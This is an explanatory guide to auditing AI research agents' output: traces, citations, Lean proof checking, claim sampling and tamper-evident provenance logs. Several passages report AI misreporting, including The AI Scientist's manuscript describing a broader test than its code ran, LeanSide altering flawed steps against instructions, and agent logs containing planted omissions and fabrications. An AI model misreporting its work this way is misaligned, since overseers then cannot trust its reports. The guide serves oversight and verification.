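# How to audit an AI system's research result when its search is too large to trace by hand

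## What an AI research system records, and how much of it there is

A research agent is an AI system that plans an inquiry, searches for material, runs tools such as code, and writes up a result over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies sell such systems to the public under names like "deep research", and AI laboratories run much larger ones on open problems in science and mathematics. Unlike a chatbot, a research agent chooses its own next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent only if it, rather than a human, makes that choice within at least one stage of the research.

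About two decades ago, the Robot Scientist project had a machine propose hypotheses about yeast genes, test them and interpret the results. According to Ding and colleagues, the machine logged its hypotheses in machine-readable form along with their provenance, meaning the recorded links from a claim back to the sources, data and steps it came from. This let an outsider check each claim. Agents built on language models rarely keep such records.

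AI research systems keep a trace, the stored record of a run, which includes prompts, search queries, pages returned, code, outputs and the model's written reasoning. The reader normally gets only the report, the finished text in which the system states its conclusions and cites its sources. A claim is one statement in a report that a checker can mark true, false or undecided. In an audit, someone other than the producer checks whether a result is right, supported and reached as described.

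### One run, from question to citation

OpenAI (2025) published a worked example in which an agent researches the economic impact of semaglutide, a drug for type 2 diabetes and obesity, on the world's healthcare systems. The example uses OpenAI's programming interface (API), which shows intermediate steps that the ChatGPT app hides.

The question may change before the research begins. OpenAI's *Deep research* explains that in ChatGPT, an intermediate model asks the user to clarify the request and then rewrites it as a longer prompt for the research model. The API leaves this step out unless the programmer adds it. An auditor who has only the words the user typed may not know what question the system answered.

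Next the agent splits the task into sub-questions. This leaves a "reasoning" entry in the trace, but the entry holds only a summary of the reasoning. The reasoning itself consists of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI returns those tokens only in encrypted form, so a programmer can pass them back to the model on a later turn but can't read them. Google leaves even the summaries off by default (*Gemini Deep Research agent*). It does offer a setting that makes the agent submit its plan for approval before starting, so a user who turns it on has a written copy of the plan.

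The record also has an entry for each search, with its search terms, and further entries for when the agent opens a page or looks for a word within one. The sample search entry that OpenAI publishes contains an identifier, a type, a status and the query, but none of the text that came back. The list of sources behind a search is an optional field that the programmer has to request. These entries do not preserve a page as it stood that day, so an auditor who wants to see it needs a snapshot, a saved copy of what the system read.

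If the agent calculates something, such as how drug prices compare between countries, the trace includes the code and, on request, its output. This is usually the most complete part of the record, since an auditor can read the code line by line and run it.

Last, the agent drafts the text and attaches citations. The trace records each citation as a title, a web address and two character positions in the report. In OpenAI's sample output, one citation follows text about weight loss of roughly 10–15% in trials. Its two positions, 237 and 331, mark the beginning and end of the bracketed link. The entry doesn't show where the 10–15% figure appears in the source, or how much of the preceding text the link is meant to support.

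Some systems add an agent that reviews the report before release. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer. It can therefore catch a contradiction in the draft, but it is unlikely to notice an earlier mistake in the search.

The reader sees the final text and its links. Searches that found nothing, pages the agent opened and dropped, code that crashed, and the plan itself appear only in the trace. Some omission is unavoidable because a report has to be short to be useful. But Rasheed and colleagues observe that when the earlier steps have drifted from the objective, the drafting step often produces fluent text that hides the weakness.

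A complete trace helps an auditor less than one might hope, because it lists queries in the order they ran, while the auditor starts from a sentence and has to work back to the passage behind it. Rasheed and colleagues argue that ordinary logs lack these links from sentences back to passages, so a careful reader spends time tracing which passage supports which sentence, what the system ignored, and where the evidence conflicts. They are arguing for a standard of their own, but OpenAI's citation format supports their claim.

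### Three questions an auditor may ask

"Checking" an AI result can mean asking whether the result is right, whether the cited sources support it, or whether the system reached it in the way it says. The second question is about entailment, which means that the source, if true, would make the claim true. The third is about faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason or citation actually produced the answer.

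A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. Rasheed and colleagues describe how ChemCrow, an agent equipped with chemistry tools, planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A report can also match its source fully when the source itself is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks claims against the wider literature as well as the cited page. It also checks claims that have no citation, often because the agent combined them from several documents.

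Rasheed and colleagues' most telling example of how a system reached its result concerns The AI Scientist, Sakana's system for writing machine-learning papers. It planned a cross-validation, a test repeated over different splits of the data, with several values of a setting called k. Later revisions of the code in effect tested only one value, but the manuscript still described the broader test. The code ran without error, and the numbers may well have been correct for the one value it tried. Someone could have caught the mismatch only by comparing the plan, the code and the manuscript.

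In mathematics, it is easier than in any other field to separate whether a result is right from how it was found. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The company released the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. This check establishes whether the proof is right, but not how the agents found it. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) asked which agents and training data OpenAI used, what prompts it gave the agents, and when. A commenter replied that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspirations. Woit answered that reproducibility was not the point. He said mathematicians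 need an account of how such results come about to understand the tools and decide how to deal with them, and that the same account would help settle who had an idea first. The commenter is right that the theorem needs no further support, but Woit was asking for an account of how it was proved.

### An ordinary run and a very large one

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports how many web addresses AI systems cited when answering 100 research queries in finance, science and technology. Of two deep research agents from 2025, OpenAI's cited an average of 41.2 addresses per query and Google's cited 113.1, though some of these addresses did not lead to a page. Models that answered after a single round of search cited between 3.0 and 24.3 addresses per query.

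The number of claims is larger still. Huang and colleagues write that a single report may contain hundreds, and that verifying one can take hours. Even at one hour each, checking 200 claims would take five working weeks. An agent typically produces such a report in well under an hour, and Google expects most tasks to finish within 20 minutes.

One person could read the whole trace of such a run if the provider released it. Google estimates that a typical task involves about 80 searches, 250,000 tokens of input and 60,000 tokens of output. Between 50% and 70% of the input is cached, which means that the model had already processed the same text at an earlier step. Without those repeats, the trace is roughly 100,000 to 140,000 words, which would take about a working day to read at 250 words a minute. The reader would still have nearly all of the checking left to do.

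The Navier–Stokes run was far beyond that. The problem asks whether the speed of a smoothly moving fluid can grow without limit in a finite time, and the agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run code, read from a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model, GPT‑6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Work on this one problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

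At three-quarters of a word per token, 130 billion tokens come to roughly 98 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 390 million minutes, or 6.5 million hours, to read them. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 3,250 years.

| Run | Text counted | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Deep Research, typical task | 135,000–185,000 tokens, new input and output | 101,000–139,000 | 7–9 hours |
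| Google Deep Research Max, large task | 350,000–530,000 tokens, new input and output | 263,000–398,000 | 18–27 hours |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | 130 billion tokens, output only | 98 billion | 3,250 working years |
| OpenAI, all problems attempted in the same effort | 300 billion tokens, output only | 225 billion | 7,500 working years |

These figures are rough, and for the mathematics they are probably too low, because nobody follows a proof in fluid dynamics at 250 words a minute and the count for the OpenAI runs leaves out everything the agents read. Reading only the 2.7 million messages, at ten seconds each, would still take nearly four working years, and the messages are probably the smaller part of the text. The runs produced about 48,000 output tokens for every message sent, which suggests that most of the output was reasoning and code that each agent produced on its own.

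The run is also hard to trace because it did not follow a single path. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that require a proof of smoothness and gave other groups the versions that require a disproof. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and included that solution in their prompts. During the effort, staff also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received guidance of this kind, so an auditor with only that group's trace could not see where some of its ideas came from.

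### Who holds the trace

The record available from a commercial deep research tool depends on how the user accesses it and on a few settings. Someone who uses the ChatGPT app sees little of the process. A programmer who uses the API receives the entries described above and can save them. If storage is left on, OpenAI also keeps its own log for 30 days, unless the programmer's organization has a Zero Data Retention arrangement, in which case OpenAI keeps no such log. A programmer who hasn't saved a copy may therefore have no record after a month.

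In a run like the Navier–Stokes one, the company holds the trace and outsiders depend on what it chooses to release. OpenAI published the write-up, the Lean version and a short description of the effort. It also offered to show its prompts to Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on a closely related problem and whose work is at the center of a dispute over credit. The offer implies that OpenAI kept the prompts, and since it can count the messages, it has presumably logged them too. Woit notes that a group of mathematicians formed to advise OpenAI has called for AI companies to release details of how they get such results.

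Research groups that build their own agents tend to publish the code but not a record of what the agent did. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance decisions) needed to reproduce a particular run. The sample is small and mostly limited to computing research, though the survey's coders agreed better on what a system had released than on more interpretive questions such as how autonomous it was. With the code alone, an outsider can start a new run but cannot recover the one that produced the paper. For the 15 or so systems that released neither traces nor seeds, the public record does not show whether anyone kept them.

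## Deciding what to check and how much

An auditor should begin by sorting the claims by whether checking them requires a trace of the search. Some come with everything an outsider needs to test them, so a missing trace hardly matters. Others are about the search itself, and nobody can judge those without knowing how it went.

### Results that anyone can test

The Jacobian conjecture shows how little an auditor may need to check. Open since 1939, it concerns maps that move each point (x, y, z) to a new point by polynomial formulas, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near a point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original, so no two points land in the same place.

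In July 2026 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that came out of work with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The announcement was the casual post on X that gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

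Part of the check can be done by hand. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The top formula then gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give 0. The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Because three points map to the same point, the map has no inverse. The rest of the check is to show that the determinant is constant, and a short calculation gives −2 at every point.

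In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao says that verifying that the map is a counterexample is extremely quick. About 1,300 terms in the determinant have to cancel, and Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. An auditor can check the map without knowing how anyone found it.

Within about a day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had checked the map in Isabelle, a proof checker separate from Lean. They also extended it to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, their paper, states that it makes no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open. A reader who saw only the post on X could easily miss that limit.

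Other finite constructions can be checked the same way. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a grid with 668 rows among recent results. Since 2005, that had been the smallest size nobody could construct. A laptop can easily check the grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

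An auditor can check code by running it, trying it on inputs with known answers, and seeing whether it produces the figures in the report. A match shows that the figures come from that code and data. Someone still has to compare the code with the description of the method, because The AI Scientist's code ran without error while its manuscript described a broader test than the code performed.

To test a prediction, an auditor needs data that the system could not have seen, so the auditor has to check dates. Epoch AI, a research group, applies this idea in a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody knew a solution to any of them as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ends earlier cannot have learned one. The models also work without internet access, using an offline collection of papers. For a forecast, the auditor would compare the training cutoff,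 and any web access, with the day the outcome became public. Someone must also have recorded every forecast beforehand, because otherwise a company could publish only the few correct ones out of hundreds.

### What a Lean check proves

Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every proof. When it accepts one, the theorem, exactly as written in Lean, follows from the definitions and axioms in the files. A proof can be made to look accepted when it wasn't, and Lean's reference manual describes increasingly strict checks against this.

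In everyday use of Lean, blue double check marks appear beside a theorem once its own proof is complete, even if an earlier result it relies on has a gap, which Lean programmers mark with the word "sorry". A command that prints the theorem's axioms exposes such gaps, because a complete proof should rely on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

For AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, the manual recommends a stricter tool called comparator. Someone the auditor trusts writes a file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator then confirms that the submitted theorem matches that statement, including every definition it uses, and that the proof adds no forbidden axioms. In its strictest mode, it also checks the proof with several independently written kernels. This caution is justified because a bug in older versions of Lean let at least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2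 pass without a normal kernel check (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*).

None of this establishes that the Lean statement means the same thing as the report's wording. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible Lean versions of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for sets of numbers, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. Only one version is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes it false, because a function has no maximum on an empty set. The third is trivially true, because choosing the same point twice satisfies it. A proof of that version would pass the same checks as a proof of the real theorem.

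Such mistakes are common enough to worry about. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems including variants. Their automated checkers flagged 4,833 possible faults, and in 398 cases a computer could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample. Many of the variants overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate. Some of the traps are specific to Lean. In its natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula that looks right can mean something else in Lean.

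A person comparing the two statements should therefore read every definition and try extreme cases, such as zero, one and the empty set. The comparison is much easier for a famous problem, because its statement gets more scrutiny. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum, Timothy Chow argued that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that some lemma in a preprint matches its Lean version. Another participant thought people had by then thoroughly examined the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

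The written proof needs its own check, even when the theorem is certainly true. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted even though the written argument was still wrong.

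Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives (successive rates of change) of another function. The closest Lean result uses five, so it is weaker. They don't say that the written lemma is wrong, and the main theorem stands either way, but a mathematician can't rely on the Lean check to use that lemma elsewhere.

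Translation may be least faithful where the original is wrong. Experts assessing *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step, judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In some of those 22 cases, the system repaired the flawed step because it would not compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

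### Claims that depend on the search

A Lean file can't show whether a theorem is new. A claim that no earlier work exists rests on a literature search, and a single old paper can refute it, however many searches found nothing. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Shih and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to go through 700 conjectures listed as open in a public database of Erdős's problems. They addressed 13, and eight of those already had solutions in the literature. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped one entry because its solution was also already in the literature.

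In the same Gemini project, most of the correct arguments answered the wrong question. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, the system produced 212 candidate solutions, of which human graders found 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those addressed the problem as intended, so an auditor who checked only the logic would have passed the other 50 as well.

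A careful novelty claim includes its limits. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that AI systems solved a problem for which no prior literature had been found as of the date of writing. It adds that a contributor with a good record of finding older solutions to such problems had looked and found none. A later auditor can test that claim. If the databases, search terms and dates were also listed, the auditor could see where nobody had looked.

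Credit often depends on how a result was reached, too. For a time, people discussing problem 728 believed that one of the AI outputs had built on a human's observation, in which case the AI systems would not have solved it on their own. They couldn't settle this from the proof alone, so they had to go back over who had supplied what, and Tao's word helped persuade them otherwise. When Claude produced a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic separated checking the proof from assessing credit. One staff member worked with Claude on a Lean version, which passes comparator, while two of the company's mathematicians examined how the result related to earlier work.

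Outside mathematics, literature syntheses raise the same difficulty. An auditor can compare each cited sentence with its source, but the conclusion also depends on which studies the agent missed or excluded. The report on semaglutide could quote ten cost studies accurately and still mislead if the agent's search terms mostly turned up studies the manufacturer funded.

Estimates can mislead in a similar way. An agent might calculate a drug's savings under 30 sets of assumptions and report only one result. Rerunning the code would reproduce that result without revealing the other 29.

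A single project can produce claims about individual results and claims about how often the system succeeds. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Anyone can test one of the 23 improvements on its own, but checking the claim that the system improves on about a third of problems requires the full list of 67.

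### When a correct result is enough

The map is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the Jacobian conjecture is true. A complete trace of the search would not change how certain the arithmetic is, even if it were full of wrong turns and lucky guesses. Reading it would also take time that the auditor could spend on claims with no independent test.

Many mathematicians want to know more than whether a result is correct. Arno van den Essen had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985 but could not tell how Alpöge had found the counterexample. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he set out to show how someone could have found one without AI, using only elementary mathematics.

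Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear expression while the other two form the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. Tao then cuts the construction down to three dimensions while keeping the determinant constant, though one step still lacks a geometric explanation that satisfies him. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI explained nothing and describe the map's coefficients as still unexplained, but Tao's construction produces them, up to simple changes of variable.

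This understanding quickly led to more counterexamples, which a bare verdict of "false" would have given nobody a way to build. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recounts that an infinite family of counterexamples appeared within a day of the announcement and a geometric explanation within four days. Gao's own construction gives counterexamples in every dimension above two and can send as many points as one likes to the same destination.

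But van den Essen and Tao worked from the finished map, so wanting to understand a result doesn't always mean you need the trace. The same was true of OpenAI's October 2026 proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical irregularity in the behavior of prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians posted ever simpler versions within weeks, one of them three pages long. Bryce Kerr, who wrote one of the new versions, generally asks an AI system for the main ideas of an AI paper and then fills in the details, rather than reading the paper directly.

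In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the day the result was announced, verifying the argument and translating it into ordinary mathematical language.

People who want to reuse the method of discovery need the trace, because they can't work out from a polynomial what the prompts contained, how many attempts failed or how much the successful one cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the paper on Epoch AI's benchmark, supplies some of this information by fixing and disclosing a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI went further in one respect in August 2026, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with the model's narration of its thinking as well as Lean proofs.

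### Ranking claims by importance and risk

Most research reports have no equivalent of Lean, so people have to check them. In Huang and colleagues' fact-checking study, specialists spent more than 400 hours on a test set of 621 claims from 15 reports. This was roughly 40 minutes per claim over four rounds, three of them with AI assistance. Huang and colleagues selected 40 claims per report instead of checking them all, favoring those that mattered most and those most likely to be wrong.

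An auditor can do something similar by hand. The first step is to list the claims, leaving out opinions and remarks too vague to verify. Huang and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim and count it as unsupported if any part of it lacks support. Splitting sentences into smaller facts would give a different error rate for the same report, so an auditor should use the same unit throughout.

To judge a claim's importance, the auditor can ask whether the report's conclusion would change if the claim were false. If the semaglutide report concludes that the drug will save health systems money, that conclusion depends on the drug's price, the number of eligible patients and the expected fall in hospital costs, but probably not on the year a regulator approved it.

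A claim's risk is how likely it is to be wrong. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found errors in AI reports that came from collecting sources, analyzing them and generalizing from them. Warning signs include a missing citation, a citation that looks out of place, a sentence that merges facts from several documents, a claim about cause and effect, and a broad statement that may have lost its qualifiers.

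### Sampling the rest

By checking a random sample of claims, an auditor can estimate an upper limit on the error rate of a whole report. If 5% of a long report's claims are false, each random draw has a 95% chance of being a true claim, and the chance of drawing 60 true claims in a row is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. So if an auditor checks 60 random claims and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of claims checked gives roughly this upper limit.

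An error rate below 5% may sound better than it is. If 13 of a report's 300 claims were false, a sample of 60 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

A sample can easily miss a small number of errors. If six of the 300 claims are false and the auditor checks 40 at random, there is a 42% chance that the sample will include none of the six. The chance of missing the first is 260/300, the chance of then missing the second is 259/299, and so on, and 42% is the product of all six fractions. The auditor would need to sample 117 claims to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false claim.

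| Random claims checked | Upper limit on the error rate if all are right (95% confidence) | Chance of missing all 6 false claims among 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 66% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 42% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The upper limits assume a very long report and are slightly cautious for one with 300 claims.

Random sampling is a poor way to protect a conclusion that rests on a few claims. If the conclusion depends on the price of semaglutide and that price is wrong, a random sample of 40 of the 300 claims will miss the error 87% of the time. Checking a dozen decisive claims in full takes less than a third of the work of checking that sample, and it covers every claim the conclusion rests on. Proofs are the extreme case, because every step that the conclusion uses is decisive. If each of 300 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the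 whole proof has only about a 5% chance of being right, so checking a sample of steps is little use.

A sensible plan for the 300-claim report might therefore check all 12 decisive claims, plus random samples of 20 of the 50 risky claims and 40 of the remaining 238 routine ones. At 40 minutes each, those 72 checks would take 48 hours. An auditor with less time should cut checks of routine claims before checks of decisive ones.

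The auditor needs to estimate errors separately for each group, having deliberately checked a larger share of the risky claims. Suppose four of the 20 risky claims checked turn out to be false, and one of the 40 routine claims. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 10 false claims among the 50 risky ones and six among the 238 routine ones, or about 16 in 288 (just over 5.5%). Pooling the two samples would give five errors in 60, or 8.3%, which overstates the error rate because risky claims are overrepresented.

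The auditor should set the sample size in advance and pick the claims with a random number generator, since people tend to choose claims that look interesting or easy to check. When a claim fails because the agent misread a source, it makes sense to check every other claim that relies on that source. Those extra checks don't belong in the error rate, because the auditor didn't choose them at random.

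All these figures assume that the checker recognizes every false claim. In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists working without help judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. If a checker catches 60% of false claims, finding no errors in a sample of 60 claims puts the true error rate below about 8%, rather than 5%.

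## Keeping a record that others can audit

An auditor who has picked 72 claims to check needs the evidence behind each one. How long it takes to gather that evidence depends on what someone saved while the agent was running. Much of the unsaved evidence will be gone by the time of the audit, because web pages change, providers retire models and logs expire.

### What to save

Ding and colleagues set a useful minimum. In their checklist, a trace counts only if it has the prompts, tool calls, model, outputs and random seed needed to reconstruct the run. A screenshot or a selected transcript does not count. For a research agent, that means saving roughly the following:

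| What to save | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt exactly as sent, including standing instructions and any rewritten version of the question | See what question the agent answered |
| Model name, version, provider and settings | Tell which of several models sold under one name did the work |
| Every query, with its date, search tool and results | See where the agent looked and where it didn't |
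| A snapshot of every page the agent read, cited or not | Compare a claim with the text the agent had |
| Code, its output, and the versions of data and software | Rerun a calculation |
| Abandoned branches, and the rule for choosing the final result | Learn how many attempts lie behind the one in the report |
| Human interventions, with times | Separate the agent's work from other people's |

The prompts need to be saved word for word because small differences matter. Ding and colleagues cite a test in which changing only a prompt's formatting moved a model's score by up to 76 points. In their sample, 71% of systems came with published prompts, but usually without the other text the system had given the model, such as retrieved pages and summaries of earlier steps. It is therefore safest to save the whole input to each model call.

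Developers seem to disclose human involvement more readily. For 88% of systems in the same sample, they stated where people can step in. These statements describe the system's design, but an auditor of the Navier–Stokes run would want to know when staff moved agents between problems and what they passed between groups.

### How systematic reviewers do it

Medical researchers have long had to document literature searches for systematic reviews, which try to find all the research on a question by a stated method. The standard checklist, *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), has 16 items, reduced from 405 candidates. Reviewers should name each database and the platform used to search it, and give the date of the last search and the number of records from each source. They should include every search strategy "copied and pasted exactly as run". One model entry begins "Embase.com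 (692 on Jan 19, 2017)" and then gives the full search terms, so a reader can repeat the search and see whether the count is plausible.

The checklist covers web searches too. Reviewers should say whether they used a site's own search box or a general search engine, and whether they took steps, such as private browsing, to avoid personalized results. If they screened only the first 20 results, they should say so and explain why.

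An agent's software can meet some of these requirements better than people do, because it can copy every query into a file automatically. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite a finding that even among reviews with a librarian as co-author, only 64% had reproducible searches.

But PRISMA-S isn't enough for an agent. A reviewer typically designs a search before running it, and a colleague can check the design first. An agent writes each query after reading the results of the last one, so a list of 80 queries doesn't show why it changed direction or stopped. Rerunning them on a live search engine may also return different pages. The log therefore needs the results themselves, in order. It also needs the total number of matches where the search tool provides it, because an agent that saw ten results out of 4,000 has seen very little of the literature.

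Jaradeh and Auer, in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, also want each statement in a report linked to the exact query behind it, a stable identifier for the source, and the reasoning step that justified including it. PRISMA-S does not cover this.

### Formats for the record

The most widely used format for such links is PROV, a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV has three basic categories. Entities are data, such as a saved price list. Activities are processes, such as a calculation. Agents are the people, organizations or software responsible. Standard relations connect them: a calculation *used* a price list, a figure *was generated by* the calculation, and the calculation *was associated with* a research agent. A program can follow these relations from a figure back to its source files.

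PROV has no categories for prompts or model calls, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It links each model call to its prompt, its response, and the model's name and settings. It also links each tool run to the model calls that informed it.

Souza and colleagues tried their record on a system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that controls a metal 3D printer. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effect of several options, and a language model picks one. Every decision feeds into the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. If a decision on layer 2 looks strange, an engineer can use the record to trace it back to the prompt and response, then forward to the later layers it affected. Souza and colleagues showed that this kind of tracing is possible, but they did not measure how often it helps people find errors.

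RO-Crate is a way to keep all the files together. Each crate is an ordinary folder with a metadata file that describes the items in it and how they relate to one another. An auditor can open a crate years later without the software that produced it.

### A record for one claim

*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a working research agent that keeps much of what an auditor needs. Whenever the agent reads a page, it stores a word-for-word quote, a summary of the finding, the criterion the finding addresses, the page's address and the search task that led there. No model rewrites these entries before the report cites them.

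The record below follows that pattern for one claim in a semaglutide report and adds the other items worth saving. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim 17 | "Semaglutide costs 40% less per month in Country A than in Country B." |
| Source 4 | Country A's price list: "90.00 per four-week pack" |
| Source 9 | Country B's price list: "150.00 per four-week pack" |
| Snapshots | Both pages as read on March 3, 2026, at 10:02 and 10:07 |
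| Query for source 9 | "semaglutide list price Country B", March 3, 10:06; 10 results saved; third opened |
| Calculation | 1 − 90/150 = 0.40; script and output saved |
| Model call | Call 31, with full prompt, response, model version and settings |
| Dropped source | Source 11, a hospital buyers' report: 120.00 in Country B after discounts |
| Human input | March 3, 9:55: the user wrote "use list prices" |

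Both quotes and the arithmetic are accurate. But the last two rows show that the agent compared list prices, as the user had asked, and then left the word "list" out of the claim. With the discounted price in Country B, the gap would be 25%. An auditor could notice this within minutes from the record, but would have little reason to look for it if they had only the report and its two links.

### What chained hashes reveal

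A record is worth less if its owner can quietly change it after a dispute begins. Hashes offer some protection. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's own contents plus the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

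Someone who edits entry 40 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later hash as well.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry held its hash. It also missed every fork, in which someone continues the log in two different ways and shows each version to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so a fork can be detected only by comparing them.

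A person who controls the whole log can rebuild it from the first entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar log, notes that only an outside copy of the hash would expose this, so a recent hash should go to someone else during the run. Bindschaedler and colleagues put their hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events, and then detected every attack they tried. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists alternatives such as trusted timestamping services and public append-only logs. For a single research project, sending the latest hash to a timestamping service each day would probably be enough.

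An auditor can check one entry without the whole log. Software can combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash is left. A company could then prove that a particular message is among the 2.7 million in the Navier–Stokes run by supplying about 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

Valid hashes and signatures don't show that the record is complete. Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by considering two runs that leave identical logs, although in one of them the agent took an extra step that its software never recorded. Every hash and signature is valid for both runs, so no test that reads only the log can tell them apart. They also report an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside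 the software caught all 28.

Besides the agent's own trace, an auditor needs a record that the agent's software doesn't write. For a research agent, it could come from the server that carries its web requests, the machine that runs its code, or the model provider's bill. A request in the server's log but not in the trace suggests an omission, and a search in the trace that never reached the server suggests a fabrication. Yue Zhao and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on which records will settle a claim such as "the trace contains every search". One missing search refutes that claim, but confirming it requires an outside record that no search could have bypassed. If that record is lost, the auditor should judge the claim "undecidable".

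### Scoring how well a report can be audited

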